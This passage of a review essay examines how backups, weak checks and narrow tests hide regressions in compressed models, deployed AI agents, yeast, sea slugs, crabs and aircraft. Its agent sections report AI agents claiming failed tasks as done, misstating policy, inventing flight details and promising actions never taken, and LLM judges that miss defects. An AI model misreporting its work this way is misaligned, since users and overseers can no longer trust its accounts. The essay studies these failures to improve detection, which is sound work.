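A model may flip an answer without having lost an ability, if it was so close to choosing either answer that a small disturbance could tip it. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) accounts for this by rerunning the uncompressed model with its questions in different orders and batches, and counting how many answers change. Only flips beyond that number are evidence of damage from compression.

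Developers rarely test whether a compressed model is equivalent to the original. Singh examined 16 published claims of equivalence and found that none had said in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. Showing that the two versions of Qwen were within two points of each other would have taken at least 2,730 problems. The way answers are marked can affect scores even more than compression does. A different rule for extracting the final answer raised one uncompressed model's score from 23.2% to 56.6% without changing the model's output.

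Worse performance on rare cases is more clearly a loss. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays and images of skin lesions. The X-ray training set had 44,625 images with no disease but only 88 of pneumomediastinum, a condition in which air collects in the middle of the chest. As the researchers pruned more heavily, performance on rarer conditions generally fell sooner and further than on common ones. They ran the same tests on the unpruned models, so the decline reflects a real loss of performance.

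Averaging over a whole test set can easily hide such a decline. The rarest condition in the X-ray test set appears in 55 of 21,081 images, so a model that lost all ability to detect it would make mistakes on only 0.3% more of the images.

The damage also depends on how a developer prunes the model. Khalid and colleagues found that removing connections at random harmed performance quickly, while SNIP, which keeps the connections that most affect the model's errors, generally preserved it best. *Input-Layer Starvation* reports that in small models for detecting network intrusions, uneven damage between classes came mostly from an avoidable feature of the pruning procedure and less from the loss of capacity.

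## Deployed agents: incident reports and audits of successful runs

It is hard to establish how often backups hide faults in deployed agents, because a developer may not know that a part has got worse until someone complains. Most of the evidence comes from reports that developers publish after finding a fault, and from audits in which researchers review completed runs to see how the agent reached its result.

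### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, reports that three changes had made the company's coding agent worse for some users.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | What users noticed | What tests showed before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | The agent seemed less intelligent | Slightly lower ability, much shorter waits |
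| Deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition | No problem |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | No problem |

The change to default reasoning was a deliberate trade-off with a known downside, so it was not a hidden regression. The deletion of old reasoning was a bug, and it is the most likely of the three to have involved masking.

Claude Code normally keeps its reasoning in the conversation history, so that the model can later see why it made each edit. Anthropic also stores recent conversations in a cache, which makes follow-up requests faster and cheaper. After a period of inactivity the cache drops the conversation, and the model has to process all of it again when the user returns. Anthropic tried to reduce that cost by deleting old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The code did something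 else:

1. Once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request told the system to keep only the latest block of reasoning and delete the rest.
2. If the user sent a message while the agent was in the middle of using a tool, the system treated it as a new turn and deleted the reasoning behind the current step too.
3. Because the deletions kept altering the conversation, later requests missed the cache and cost more to process.

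The agent kept working, but with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than expected, which Anthropic attributes to cache misses. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests (which check small pieces of code), end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Finding the cause took more than a week.

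The agent may well have compensated. The bug deleted its reasoning but left its edits and tool calls in the history, so an agent that had forgotten why it changed a file could often work it out again. This is an inference that Anthropic does not make, and the company gives simpler reasons for missing the bug. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, so a test that ran without a break would never trigger it. A separate change to how the program displays reasoning also happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Compensation cannot explain why these tests missed the bug, because the bug did not occur in them. Testing for compensation would require resuming the same idle sessions with and without the bug, and checking whether the agent completed as many tasks with the bug but needed more steps.

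Narrow testing better explains why Anthropic missed the decline caused by the instruction to write less. The instruction limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests showed no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the agent's standing instructions to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of the same agent can differ by more than that, so a drop of this size is easy to miss even with the right test.

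### Complaints about Claude and Codex in 2025

Anthropic had come closer to describing compensation after an earlier incident, in which three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the decline looked like normal variation at first. Willison's blog post *Anthropic status* (2025) reports that one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for almost a month, and another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 for ten days. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), also lists Opus 3 as affected.

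In a later post, *Anthropic*, Willison quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the problem "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Here a developer does name compensation as a cause. Dilution probably also played a part, since the longest-lasting of these bugs affected so few requests, but we can't tell from the remark how much each contributed.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several smaller faults and gradual shifts in the agent's behaviour, but no single large fault. New features had encouraged some of these shifts. One such feature was compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the agent can continue it.

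OpenAI's investigation missed at least one fault of the kind it was meant to find. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, describes a fault that first shipped on 1 October 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings. The fault had lasted more than three months when the user reported its cause, with a way to reproduce it, on 8 January 2026. There is no evidence that a backup helped to hide it.

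### Fallbacks in a personal assistant

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a smaller system in much more detail. Wu runs a personal assistant that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily summary, and can use models from eight providers. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while its automatic checks reported no problem. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests, but most incidents were found because a person reading the output noticed something odd. Wu's system is probably the production system that *Outcome Monitors* cites for its 70% figure, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

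One incident looks like a true masked regression. The main model provider had been failing, so the system stopped sending it requests and switched to a fallback provider. The fallback evidently kept the daytime jobs running, which hid the loss of the main provider until those jobs used up the fallback's free allowance. The evening summary then failed two days in a row. The alert contained only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", because three programs in succession had each dropped part of the explanation.

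In another incident, a component looked for a file in three places, but the live system kept it somewhere else. For five days, the component fell back to working without a filter. It logged this, but nobody read the log, and the tests passed because they put the file where the code looked for it. The fallback masked the fault, though this was not strictly a regression, because the new code had never worked in live use.

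A fallback can also hide a failure without doing the job. When a model failed to produce a weekly review, a simple program sent out leftover headings in its place, and a status file recorded that the model had written the review. The output looked plausible enough to escape notice for weeks. In another incident, which involved no fallback, error messages got into the notes a model was supposed to analyse, and the model turned them into a confident report of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both failures went unnoticed because the system produced text of the expected kind, even though no pathway had completed the task.

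Wu classified the incidents with help from Claude, which had also helped build the system and write the paper. No outsider checked the classification. The examples are therefore more useful than the percentages, which also come from a single system with an unusually attentive owner.

### An ordering agent that stopped placing orders

Before Zhang and colleagues tested the food-ordering agent layer by layer, it had a serious regression. The agent must not place an order until the customer explicitly confirms it. It had occasionally broken this rule, so the developers tightened the check, but they made it too strict. In about half of the conversations in the affected period, the customer confirmed an order and the agent did not place it. The grades from the agent's automatic judge, a language model that evaluates conversations, barely changed. The developers found the fault only when people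 read the transcripts in full.

No other pathway placed the orders, so this was not masking. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) explains how the automatic checks on the same agent could miss such obvious failures. The pass-or-fail check flagged none of the 100 simulated conversations in one batch, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

The judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described a problem with confirmation or the shopping cart. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 problems under brand voice. The developers had never connected these scores to the pass-or-fail check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules.

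Statisticians can sometimes correct for a check that misses defects. The standard formula is

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of faulty conversations that the check flags, and specificity is the share of sound ones that it passes. If a check with a sensitivity of 0.2 and perfect specificity flags 10% of conversations, the estimated true rate is 50%. If it flags none, the estimate is zero, whatever the true rate. A developer who sees no failures from such a check has learned almost nothing.

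Human review also misses defects. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one flagged 15 and the other 9, and they agreed on only 8. The simulated conversations included more complicated requests than ordinary customers would make, so the automatic check might miss a smaller share of defects in normal use. Still, several defects in a later batch were ones the developers had already fixed once, so the check was missing real regressions.

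### Right results, broken rules

Audits of completed runs can find problems that no user noticed, because they don't depend on complaints. *Beyond Task Completion*, which introduced the term "corrupt success", audits three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. The benchmark mainly checks whether the agent leaves the right entries in a database.

The researchers had GPT-5 check each run against six further requirements. The agent had to follow company policy, describe the policy correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. A successful run that broke any of them counted as corrupt.

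| Model and setting | Success rate | Success rate with all six requirements met | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

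The extra requirements change which model looks better. In retail, Mistral beats Kimi by 7 points on database results alone but trails it by 11 when the extra requirements are included. The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action, got the customer's agreement and never carried it out, while Mistral miscalculated refunds and invented flight details.

The researchers examined all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. They checked only the errors that GPT-5 had flagged, and GPT-5 may have missed others. They also found flaws in the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, which stopped the agent from acting and led to some accidental successes.

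*Beyond Task Completion* shows a metric that doesn't measure the faulty behaviour. If an agent misstates the refund policy but records the right refund, no backup has corrected the misstatement, so removing a backup would not reveal the problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a similar case from a study by Pandey, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output variety fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level.

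### Failed tasks that agents report as done

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studies "false success", in which an agent says it has finished a task but the result is wrong. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains no refund.

Advani examined 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Among the 1,730 runs that failed, the agent claimed success in 45% of the airline cases and 47% of the retail cases, but only 3% of the telecom cases. The telecom rate may be lower because the simulated customer could check the results independently, but telecom also differs from the other two settings in other ways.

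These figures are shares of failures. False success made up about 6% of all runs. The labels come from searching the agent's last message for typical phrases, a method that matched human judgement in 91.5% of 200 cases.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, so there are no phrases to interpret. Agents had recorded "success" in 76% of 1,879 failed runs. That figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o, and excludes agents that stopped without recording anything.

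A benchmark that inspects the database will count all of these runs as failures. A developer who relies on what the agent reports will count them as successes. If the true success rate is *s* and the agent claims success in a share *f* of its failures, then

reported success = *s* + (1 − *s*)*f*

This is the two-pathway formula with *f* in place of the backup's success rate, so false claims hide a regression from the developer just as a backup would. With *f* = 0.47, a fall in the true success rate from 80% to 60% would look like a fall from 89% to 79%. But users get no benefit, because a false claim doesn't complete the failed task as a backup would.

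Having another language model check the runs helps only modestly. Given one false success and one real success from tau2-bench, Advani's best judge would rate the false one as more suspicious about 65% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of completion. A simple statistical classifier trained on the words in earlier runs reached 83% on tasks it had not seen.

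### Failures before and after the tested step

Developers who look only at the final result can also misjudge which step of a task has got worse. *Beyond End-to-End Success* addresses this by recording "exposure", the first point in a run at which the agent could use the ability being tested. In one security task, the agent has to find a piece of information and use it several steps later. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the information in only 6 of its first 15 runs, but completed the task in 5 of those 6.

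The researchers then ran a larger experiment on the same task with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash. The results below come from runs where the agent received a neutral message with no useful hint.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Found the information | 57 of 87 (66%) | 90 of 91 (99%) |
| Completed the task after finding it | 56 of 57 (98%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |
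| Completed the task overall | 56 of 87 (64%) | 40 of 91 (44%) |

Success after exposure fell by 54 points, but the overall success rate fell by only 20 points because the newer model was much better at finding the information. If it had found the information only as often as the older model, its overall success rate would have been about 29%. An improvement in one step hid much of a decline in the next. This differs from masking because the steps follow one another and neither can substitute for the other.

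The older model may have found the information mainly in the easier runs, which would inflate its 98%. The study also doesn't establish why the newer model failed later on. The newer model may have been less suited to the test's harness, in which case the regression comes from the combination of model and harness, not just the model.

Developers also can't assume that a fix for one model will help the next. A hint about which services used the web and which used remote login helped Gemini 2.5 Flash find the information more often, in 95% of runs, but lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate to 79%.

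### Runs that depart from the usual tools

An agent that works around a broken tool will often call a different one, so an unusual set of tools might be a sign of masking. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) measured how far runs departed from the usual tools in Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. A task's usual tools are those that appear in more than half of its successful runs, excluding runs by models from the same family as the one under study. The overlap between a run and this set is the number of tools in both divided by the number in either.

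Lee looked at 488 cases in which the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task. On average, the overlap was 0.060 higher in successful runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. An unusual call also raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next call would be unusual.

Lee concludes that random departures cause many failures. But the difference between successful and failed runs was too small to detect in the first half of a run, so the reverse is also possible. An agent that has already made a mistake may try unusual tools because the usual ones no longer help. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor could cause both the departures and the failures. A temporary tool fault could do this.

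The runs that matter for detecting masking are those that depart from the usual tools and still succeed. They must be fairly common, because successful runs had the higher overlap in only about 60% of cases. Some may have relied on a working backup, while others may have followed another valid route. Lee's measure can't distinguish these cases because it ignores the order of the calls and whether any tool had failed. It also works poorly when a task has several equally good solutions, because few tools then appear in most successful runs. And it would miss a backup that uses no tool, such as the model's own knowledge.

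### Regressions that nobody reports

Incident reports cover only the faults that someone noticed. Wu points out that the 22 failures exclude any still undetected when the study ended, so the longest may have lasted well over 60 days. This bias is especially strong for masked regressions, because a user whose task succeeds has little reason to complain. The better a backup works, the less likely anyone is to report the fault behind it. Reported faults will tend to be those whose backup ran out, as in Wu's evening summary, or that had a visible side effect, as with Claude Code's usage limits. These reports can show that masking happens in deployed agents, but finding few clear cases doesn't mean that it is rare.

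The audits include runs that nobody complained about, but they use benchmarks and mostly compare one model with another. To estimate how common masked regressions are, researchers would need to sample successful runs from the same deployed agent before and after each of many changes, and record which pathway produced each result.

Checks based on past incidents have the same bias. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would not have fully caught any of them. The checks added afterwards would have largely prevented 13 from happening again. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up on the same system, tested an automatic observer meant to detect what a user would notice. The observer detected all six known regressions in the test but none of four held-out incidents. It also had ten silent failures of its own during development.

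## Biology: lesions and gene deletions without symptoms

Masked regressions in deployed agents are hard to study partly because nobody knows which part has failed. Biologists avoid this problem by deliberately deleting a gene or cutting a nerve to see what changes. Often the organism seems unaffected.

### Degeneracy and duplication

In 2001, the biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally distinguished degeneracy, in which different parts can perform the same function, from redundancy, in which identical parts do. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* (Rathour and Narayanan, 2019) quotes Edelman and Gally's view that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations, and that natural selection both depends on it and inevitably produces it.

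Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues (2010), in *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, use boats to illustrate the difference between redundancy and degeneracy. A boat with two engines has redundancy, while one with sails and oars has degeneracy. Contaminated fuel could stop both engines, but calm weather stops only the sails. However, oars replace sails less exactly than one engine replaces another, so anyone who timed the journey would probably notice the change.

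Whitacre (2010), in *Degeneracy*, gives glucose metabolism as a classic biological example. Cells can break down glucose by glycolysis, which mainly provides energy, or by the pentose phosphate pathway, which mainly provides materials for building other molecules. Either pathway can replace the other, but their overall effects differ. A test that checked only whether a cell used up its glucose could therefore miss the loss of either pathway.

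Whitacre's other example is a family of yeast proteins called adhesins, which help cells stick to things. Each normally has its own role. They can do each other's jobs, but only if the cell changes how much of them it makes. Whitacre says nobody knows how much degeneracy contributes to the overall robustness of living things.

### Thousands of yeast deletions

Baker's yeast has the most complete record of what happens when an organism loses a gene. In 2002, a group of laboratories released a collection of about 5,000 strains, each missing a different gene. About 80% of yeast gene deletions have no obvious effect in a nutrient-rich broth. But in 2008, researchers reported 1,144 growth tests under various chemical and environmental stresses, and 97% of the deletions affected growth in at least one test.

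In *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*, Turco, Chang and colleagues (2023) combined 14,495 screens from 531 publications. They called an effect strong if a strain differed from the most typical strain by more than three standard deviations. Virtually every deletion had a strong effect in at least one screen, but the median deletion had one in only 0.6% of screens. At that rate, a researcher would need about 115 randomly chosen screens for an even chance of seeing a strong effect, and about 380 for a 90% chance.

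Some of these effects are probably noise. If the scores followed a bell curve, a strain with nothing wrong would cross the threshold in about one screen in 370, so a single strong result among thousands is poor evidence that a gene matters. Repeated tests give better evidence. In eight independent screens of growth on glycerol, an average of 71% of the strains that did badly in any one screen did badly in at least five of the eight.

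A gene deletion can look harmless because a backup compensates for the loss, or because researchers seldom run a test that requires the gene. Turco and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing how often the genes for each process had strong effects with how often they interacted with other genes in deletion experiments. The two were strongly correlated (0.63), which suggests that compensation matters. But genes that control transport within the cell had strong effects more often than expected from their interactions, perhaps because researchers had tested that process more often.

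The genes for making tryptophan, one of the building blocks of proteins, show how an apparently unrelated change can expose a loss. A yeast strain that can't make tryptophan can still take it in from the medium, but it fails to grow when the medium contains too little. It also fails in the cold and under high pressure, because yeast then makes less of its main tryptophan importer. Strains missing the genes for making tryptophan or its precursor were sensitive to 1,138 chemicals, and Turco and colleagues infer that these chemicals interfere with the uptake or use of tryptophan. A researcher who saw only that a drug harmed such a strain might not suspect a nutrient shortage.

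A chemical can therefore substitute for a second deletion. *Chemical-genetic profile analysis of five inhibitory compounds in yeast* calls this a "double hit", in which a deletion disables one pathway and a chemical disables an overlapping one.

### Deleting genes in combination

Suppose a cell needs either gene A or gene B to grow. Because each gene backs up the other, deleting one at a time gives the false impression that neither is needed. In *Can single knockouts accurately single out gene functions?*, Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues (2008) set out to measure how misleading single deletions are. A *knockout* is a deletion that removes a gene's function completely, and two genes are *synthetic lethal* if the organism survives the loss of either but not of both.

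| Deleted genes | Growth |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| A and B | 0 |

Deleting gene A or gene B alone does not reduce the cell's growth, so single knockouts give both a score of 0. Deutscher and colleagues instead use the *Shapley value*, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings according to what each member contributes. A researcher deletes the genes one after another, in every possible order, and averages the growth lost when each gene is deleted. If A is deleted first, the loss is 0 for A and 1 for B, and if B is deleted first, the losses are reversed. Each gene therefore gets a value of ½, and the two values add up to the cell's total growth.

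Now suppose the cell also needs gene C, which has no backup. Growth stops at the deletion of C in four of the six possible deletion orders, at A in one and at B in one, so C gets ⅔ and A and B get ⅙ each. C still ranks far above the others, but A and B no longer appear useless.

In the two-gene case, the Birnbaum importance of A is 0 while B works and 1 once B is gone. The Shapley value averages the two, giving every order of deletion the same weight regardless of how likely each failure is. It is therefore a poor estimate of how often losing A would cause harm.

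Deutscher and colleagues applied the method to a computer model of yeast metabolism with 619 genes. Single knockouts identified 131 genes that contributed to growth, and combined knockouts identified 215. The genes that single knockouts missed contributed little to overall growth, because the 101 essential genes accounted for about 95% of it. But for some narrower tasks, such as making one particular amino acid, single knockouts found only 20% of the contributing genes, and those genes accounted for only 40% of the total contribution. A cell needs all of these products to grow, so a gene that is essential for making any one of them is essential for growth, and such genes account for most of the measured contribution to growth.

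The model calculates the best growth that the remaining genes allow. This amounts to assuming that a cell always makes full use of its backups, so more gene losses may appear harmless in the model than in a real cell.

Laboratory evidence confirms that synthetic lethality exists, although few gene pairs show it. Deutscher and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tested some 600,000 pairs of yeast genes and found about 4,000 synthetic lethal pairs. These pairs involved about 1,000 genes, or 16% of the genome, almost all of them non-essential on their own.

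Testing larger groups quickly becomes impractical. The model has 518 non-essential genes, which make about 134,000 pairs, 23 million groups of three and 3 billion groups of four. Deutscher and colleagues tested every pair but only 2 million groups of each larger size. The share of groups that were lethal fell as the groups grew, but the estimated number of lethal groups rose, to about 200,000 groups of four.

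### Sea slugs that swim alike

Healthy animals can also differ in hidden ways. The sea slug *Tritonia* escapes from predators by bending its body back and forth. In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) cut a nerve that connects two sides of the brain in 11 animals and performed a sham operation on 11 others. Before the cut, the animals swam similarly. Afterwards, the standard deviation in the number of bends rose from 21% of the mean to 64%, because some animals could hardly swim and others had lost very little. Isolated brains varied in the same way. The cut reduced the number of bursts of swimming activity from six to two in one brain, and from six to five in another.

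The difference came from the connection between two neurons, C2 and VSI. Swimming requires C2 to excite VSI, which can start its signals on either side of the brain. After the cut, VSI can start them only on the side nearer to its cell body. On that side C2 also inhibits VSI, more strongly in some animals than in others. Strong inhibition does not disrupt swimming while VSI can start signals on the far side, but it can stop the swimming rhythm after the cut.

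To test this explanation, Sakurai and colleagues injected current into VSI to imitate stronger inhibition. While the nerve was intact, the number of bursts did not change measurably. After they disconnected it, the extra inhibition increased the average loss of bursts from about 25% to 58%, and imitating weaker inhibition almost eliminated the loss. This is a close biological equivalent of a masked regression, because the researchers weakened one pathway in a working brain and saw no effect until they removed the other. However, the intact nerve masked only the effect of stronger inhibition. Imitating weaker inhibition in an intact brain increased the number of bursts by 27%.

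Where VSI's signals started before the cut partly predicted the damage. In 5 of 69 brains, all the signals started on the near side, and in 17 they all started on the far side. The brains that already used the near side lost significantly fewer bursts after the cut.

*The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability* (Tamvacakis, Lillvis and colleagues, 2022) describes another sea slug, *Pleurobranchaea*, in which fewer than 30% of animals swim when provoked on a given day. The same animal may swim on one day and not on another, so a difference between two animals on one day doesn't show that only one of them can swim.

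### Crab rhythms under heat and acid

A small cluster of neurons controls the rhythmic movements of a crab's stomach. Different crabs produce similar rhythms even though, according to *Differential Resilience to Perturbation of Circuits with Similar Performance*, some of the properties that shape them vary two- to sixfold. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* (Bernard, 2023) reproduces an earlier simulation of two such circuits with very different connections and electrical properties but nearly the same activity.

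Bernard warns that averages can be meaningless in such systems. If one animal's rhythm depends on an electrical current and another's does not, a drug that blocks the current might weaken the first rhythm by 40% and leave the second unchanged. The average reduction of 20% would describe neither animal.

Heat reveals some of these differences. *Robustness of a rhythmic circuit to short- and long-term temperature changes* (2012) reports that the relative timing of the neurons in the pyloric rhythm, one of the stomach rhythms, barely changes between 7 and 23°C. At higher temperatures, the pace-setting neurons' speed varies widely from crab to crab. *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator* reproduces this pattern with simulated neurons, which can fire at almost the same pace as one another at 10 to 11°C but diverge when heated.

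A crab's circuit can also move closer to failure without any obvious change in its output. Hampton, Kedia and Marder (2024), in *Alterations in network robustness upon simultaneous temperature and pH perturbations*, heated circuits in 2°C steps under normal, acidic and alkaline conditions. The rhythms looked much the same in all three conditions until they were close to breaking down, which happened at lower temperatures in the acidic and alkaline conditions. A test at ordinary temperatures would have missed this loss of tolerance.

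Circuits that work differently can still respond to some stresses in the same way. Powell and colleagues (2021) studied two arrangements of a crab circuit that produce similar chewing rhythms. Input from a sensory neuron affected both rhythms in the same way, but a hormone affected them differently. A researcher who tested only the sensory input could have concluded that the two arrangements were the same.

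### Degeneracy and compensation

A system can have degeneracy even if deleting a part causes a deficit, because degeneracy does not guarantee that an organism will switch to another combination of parts when it loses one. Rathour and Narayanan call it a common misconception that such a deficit rules out degeneracy.

They give several reasons why a degenerate system might still show a deficit. It may adapt in a way that preserves some functions but not the one the researcher measured. The adaptation may even cause the deficit. Individuals also depend on the same part to different degrees. Finally, an animal that lacks a gene from conception can adjust as it develops, whereas one that suddenly loses the gene's protein has had no time to adjust.

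The answer can also depend on how a researcher defines the function. Some neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, *resonate*, or respond most strongly to inputs at a certain frequency. Several kinds of ion channel in these neurons can produce resonance, and a neuron with two kinds stops resonating only if it loses both. But if the researcher requires the neuron to resonate at exactly its original strength, it may fail the test after losing only one.

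*Tritonia* shows both degeneracy and compensation. VSI already had a backup before the cut, because it could start signals on either side of the brain. Over the hours after the cut, animals that had lost the ability to swim could recover it by recruiting more neurons. *Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit* found that these neurons came from outside the usual swimming circuit, and that animals that recruited more of them recovered better. A researcher who tested the animals only the next day could underestimate the damage from the cut.

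### From organisms to agents

The biology supports testing agents under many conditions and removing their parts in combination, as researchers have also done with the backup heads in language models. Testing combinations is much more manageable in an agent than in yeast, because an agent with five parts has only 32 possible combinations.

The Shapley value also works for the agent that could query a database through a translator or by guessing names. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the translator's value is 30.0 points, which is the average loss from removing it with and without guessable names. The same calculation gives the guessable names a value of 27.8 points. Measuring only the loss from removing each one alone would have given the translator 3.2 points and the names 1.0.

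We can't use the yeast figures to estimate how common masking is in agents, because organisms and agents acquire their backups differently. Whitacre repeats Edelman and Gally's observation that planners usually give each component one function and add predictable spares, whereas evolution produces parts whose functions overlap. An AI agent has both kinds of backup, and its developers can list its fallback tools more easily than the tasks the model could do without those tools.

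A degenerate part in an organism usually has its own function, and natural selection can preserve it for that reason. An AI agent's fallback tool may do nothing until the main tool fails, so an update could break it without anyone noticing.

Animals also adjust over time. *How can motor systems retain performance over a wide temperature range?* describes crabs caught after an unusually warm winter. Their pyloric rhythm was normal at low temperatures but did not break down until 36 to 37°C, a much higher temperature than in previous years. The model in a deployed agent usually stays fixed between updates, so it can't build up tolerance like this, although the agent's saved memory may change. This makes experiments on agents easier to interpret. A developer who has kept the old version can restore one part and repeat the same tasks. By contrast, Sakurai and colleagues could reverse the changes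 they had imitated with electric current, but they could not reverse the cut.

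## Engineering: undetected failures in redundant systems

Engineers have dealt with masked failures for much longer than AI developers. Aircraft, power stations and chemical plants contain duplicate parts, and one of a pair can fail with no visible effect while the other works. Several industries therefore have rules and formulas for finding such failures before the second part fails too.

### Closed valves at Three Mile Island

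On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, stopped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but no water got through because a valve on each of the two emergency lines was closed. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier and probably never reopened them. Lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light and nobody noticed the other. An operator opened the valves after eight minutes.

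The emergency supply had apparently been out of action for two days, which went unnoticed because the main pumps were still working. Its two lines were meant to back each other up, but a single test had disabled both, a common-cause failure.

However, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the closed valves, which blocked emergency water for eight minutes, had no significant effect on the outcome, although they added to the operators' confusion. The core overheated mainly because a relief valve stuck open and the operators, not realising that the reactor was losing coolant, cut back its emergency cooling.

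In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a general weakness of "defence in depth", the practice of protecting a plant with several layers of safeguards. When someone neglects one safeguard, nothing visible happens, because the others still hold. Staff under pressure to save money or effort get no sign that they have gone too far, so the safeguards tend to decay over time. On this account, hidden failures occur partly because people have little reason to maintain a part whose failure seems to have no effect.

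### The US aviation rule

In August 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule on hidden failures in airliners and other large aircraft. *System Safety Assessments* (FAA, 2024) explains that earlier US rules did not prevent the agency from certifying an aircraft in which a hidden failure, combined with one other failure, could cause a catastrophe.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide to complying with the rule, defines a latent failure as one "not detected or annunciated when it occurs". The rule defines a *significant latent failure* as one that would produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with one or more specific failures or events. A catastrophic condition would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

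Under § 25.1309(b)(4), each significant latent failure "must be eliminated as far as practical". This often means adding a monitor that reports the failure, so that it is no longer latent. If elimination isn't practical, the manufacturer must minimise the failure's latency, which is how long it can go unnoticed.

A stricter provision, § 25.1309(b)(5), covers any catastrophe that two failures could cause together, if either of them could be latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that:

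1. It is impractical to provide additional fault tolerance.
2. Once any single latent failure has occurred, the average probability that later failures will complete the catastrophe is "remote", which in numbers means about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less.
3. The probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with each active failure add up to no more than 1/1000.

The FAA cites its response to the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004 as an example of additional fault tolerance. The agency required a third lock on the thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. With the third lock, two failures were no longer enough to cause the same accident.

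These limits supplement an older requirement that a catastrophic condition have an average probability of about 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. An average can meet that requirement even when a minority of flights are much more dangerous. Suppose one aircraft in ten has a latent failure, and the second failure needed for a crash has a probability of 1 in 100 million per hour. The average risk is 1 in a billion per hour, which is acceptable under the older requirement, but a tenth of the fleet is one failure away from a crash. The 1/1000 limit forbids this. At that limit, the second failure can have a probability of up to about 1 in a million per hour before the average exceeds the older requirement.

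The FAA originally proposed the 1/1000 limit for every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where a catastrophe required four or five failures together. The FAA removed the limit from (b)(4) but kept it in the guide as one acceptable way to show that latency is minimal. The manufacturer multiplies the failure rate by the time the failure could go unnoticed, so a part that fails undetected once per 100,000 hours on average would need a check every 100 hours to meet the limit.

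Under § 25.1309(e), the manufacturer must also establish "certification maintenance requirements" as necessary to prevent these dangerous conditions. These are mandatory scheduled tasks, which the manufacturer must include in the aircraft's maintenance instructions. Airbus suggested that the rule say these tasks "detect" failures rather than "prevent" them, but the FAA kept "prevent" because detecting a latent failure is meant to stop the dangerous condition from developing.

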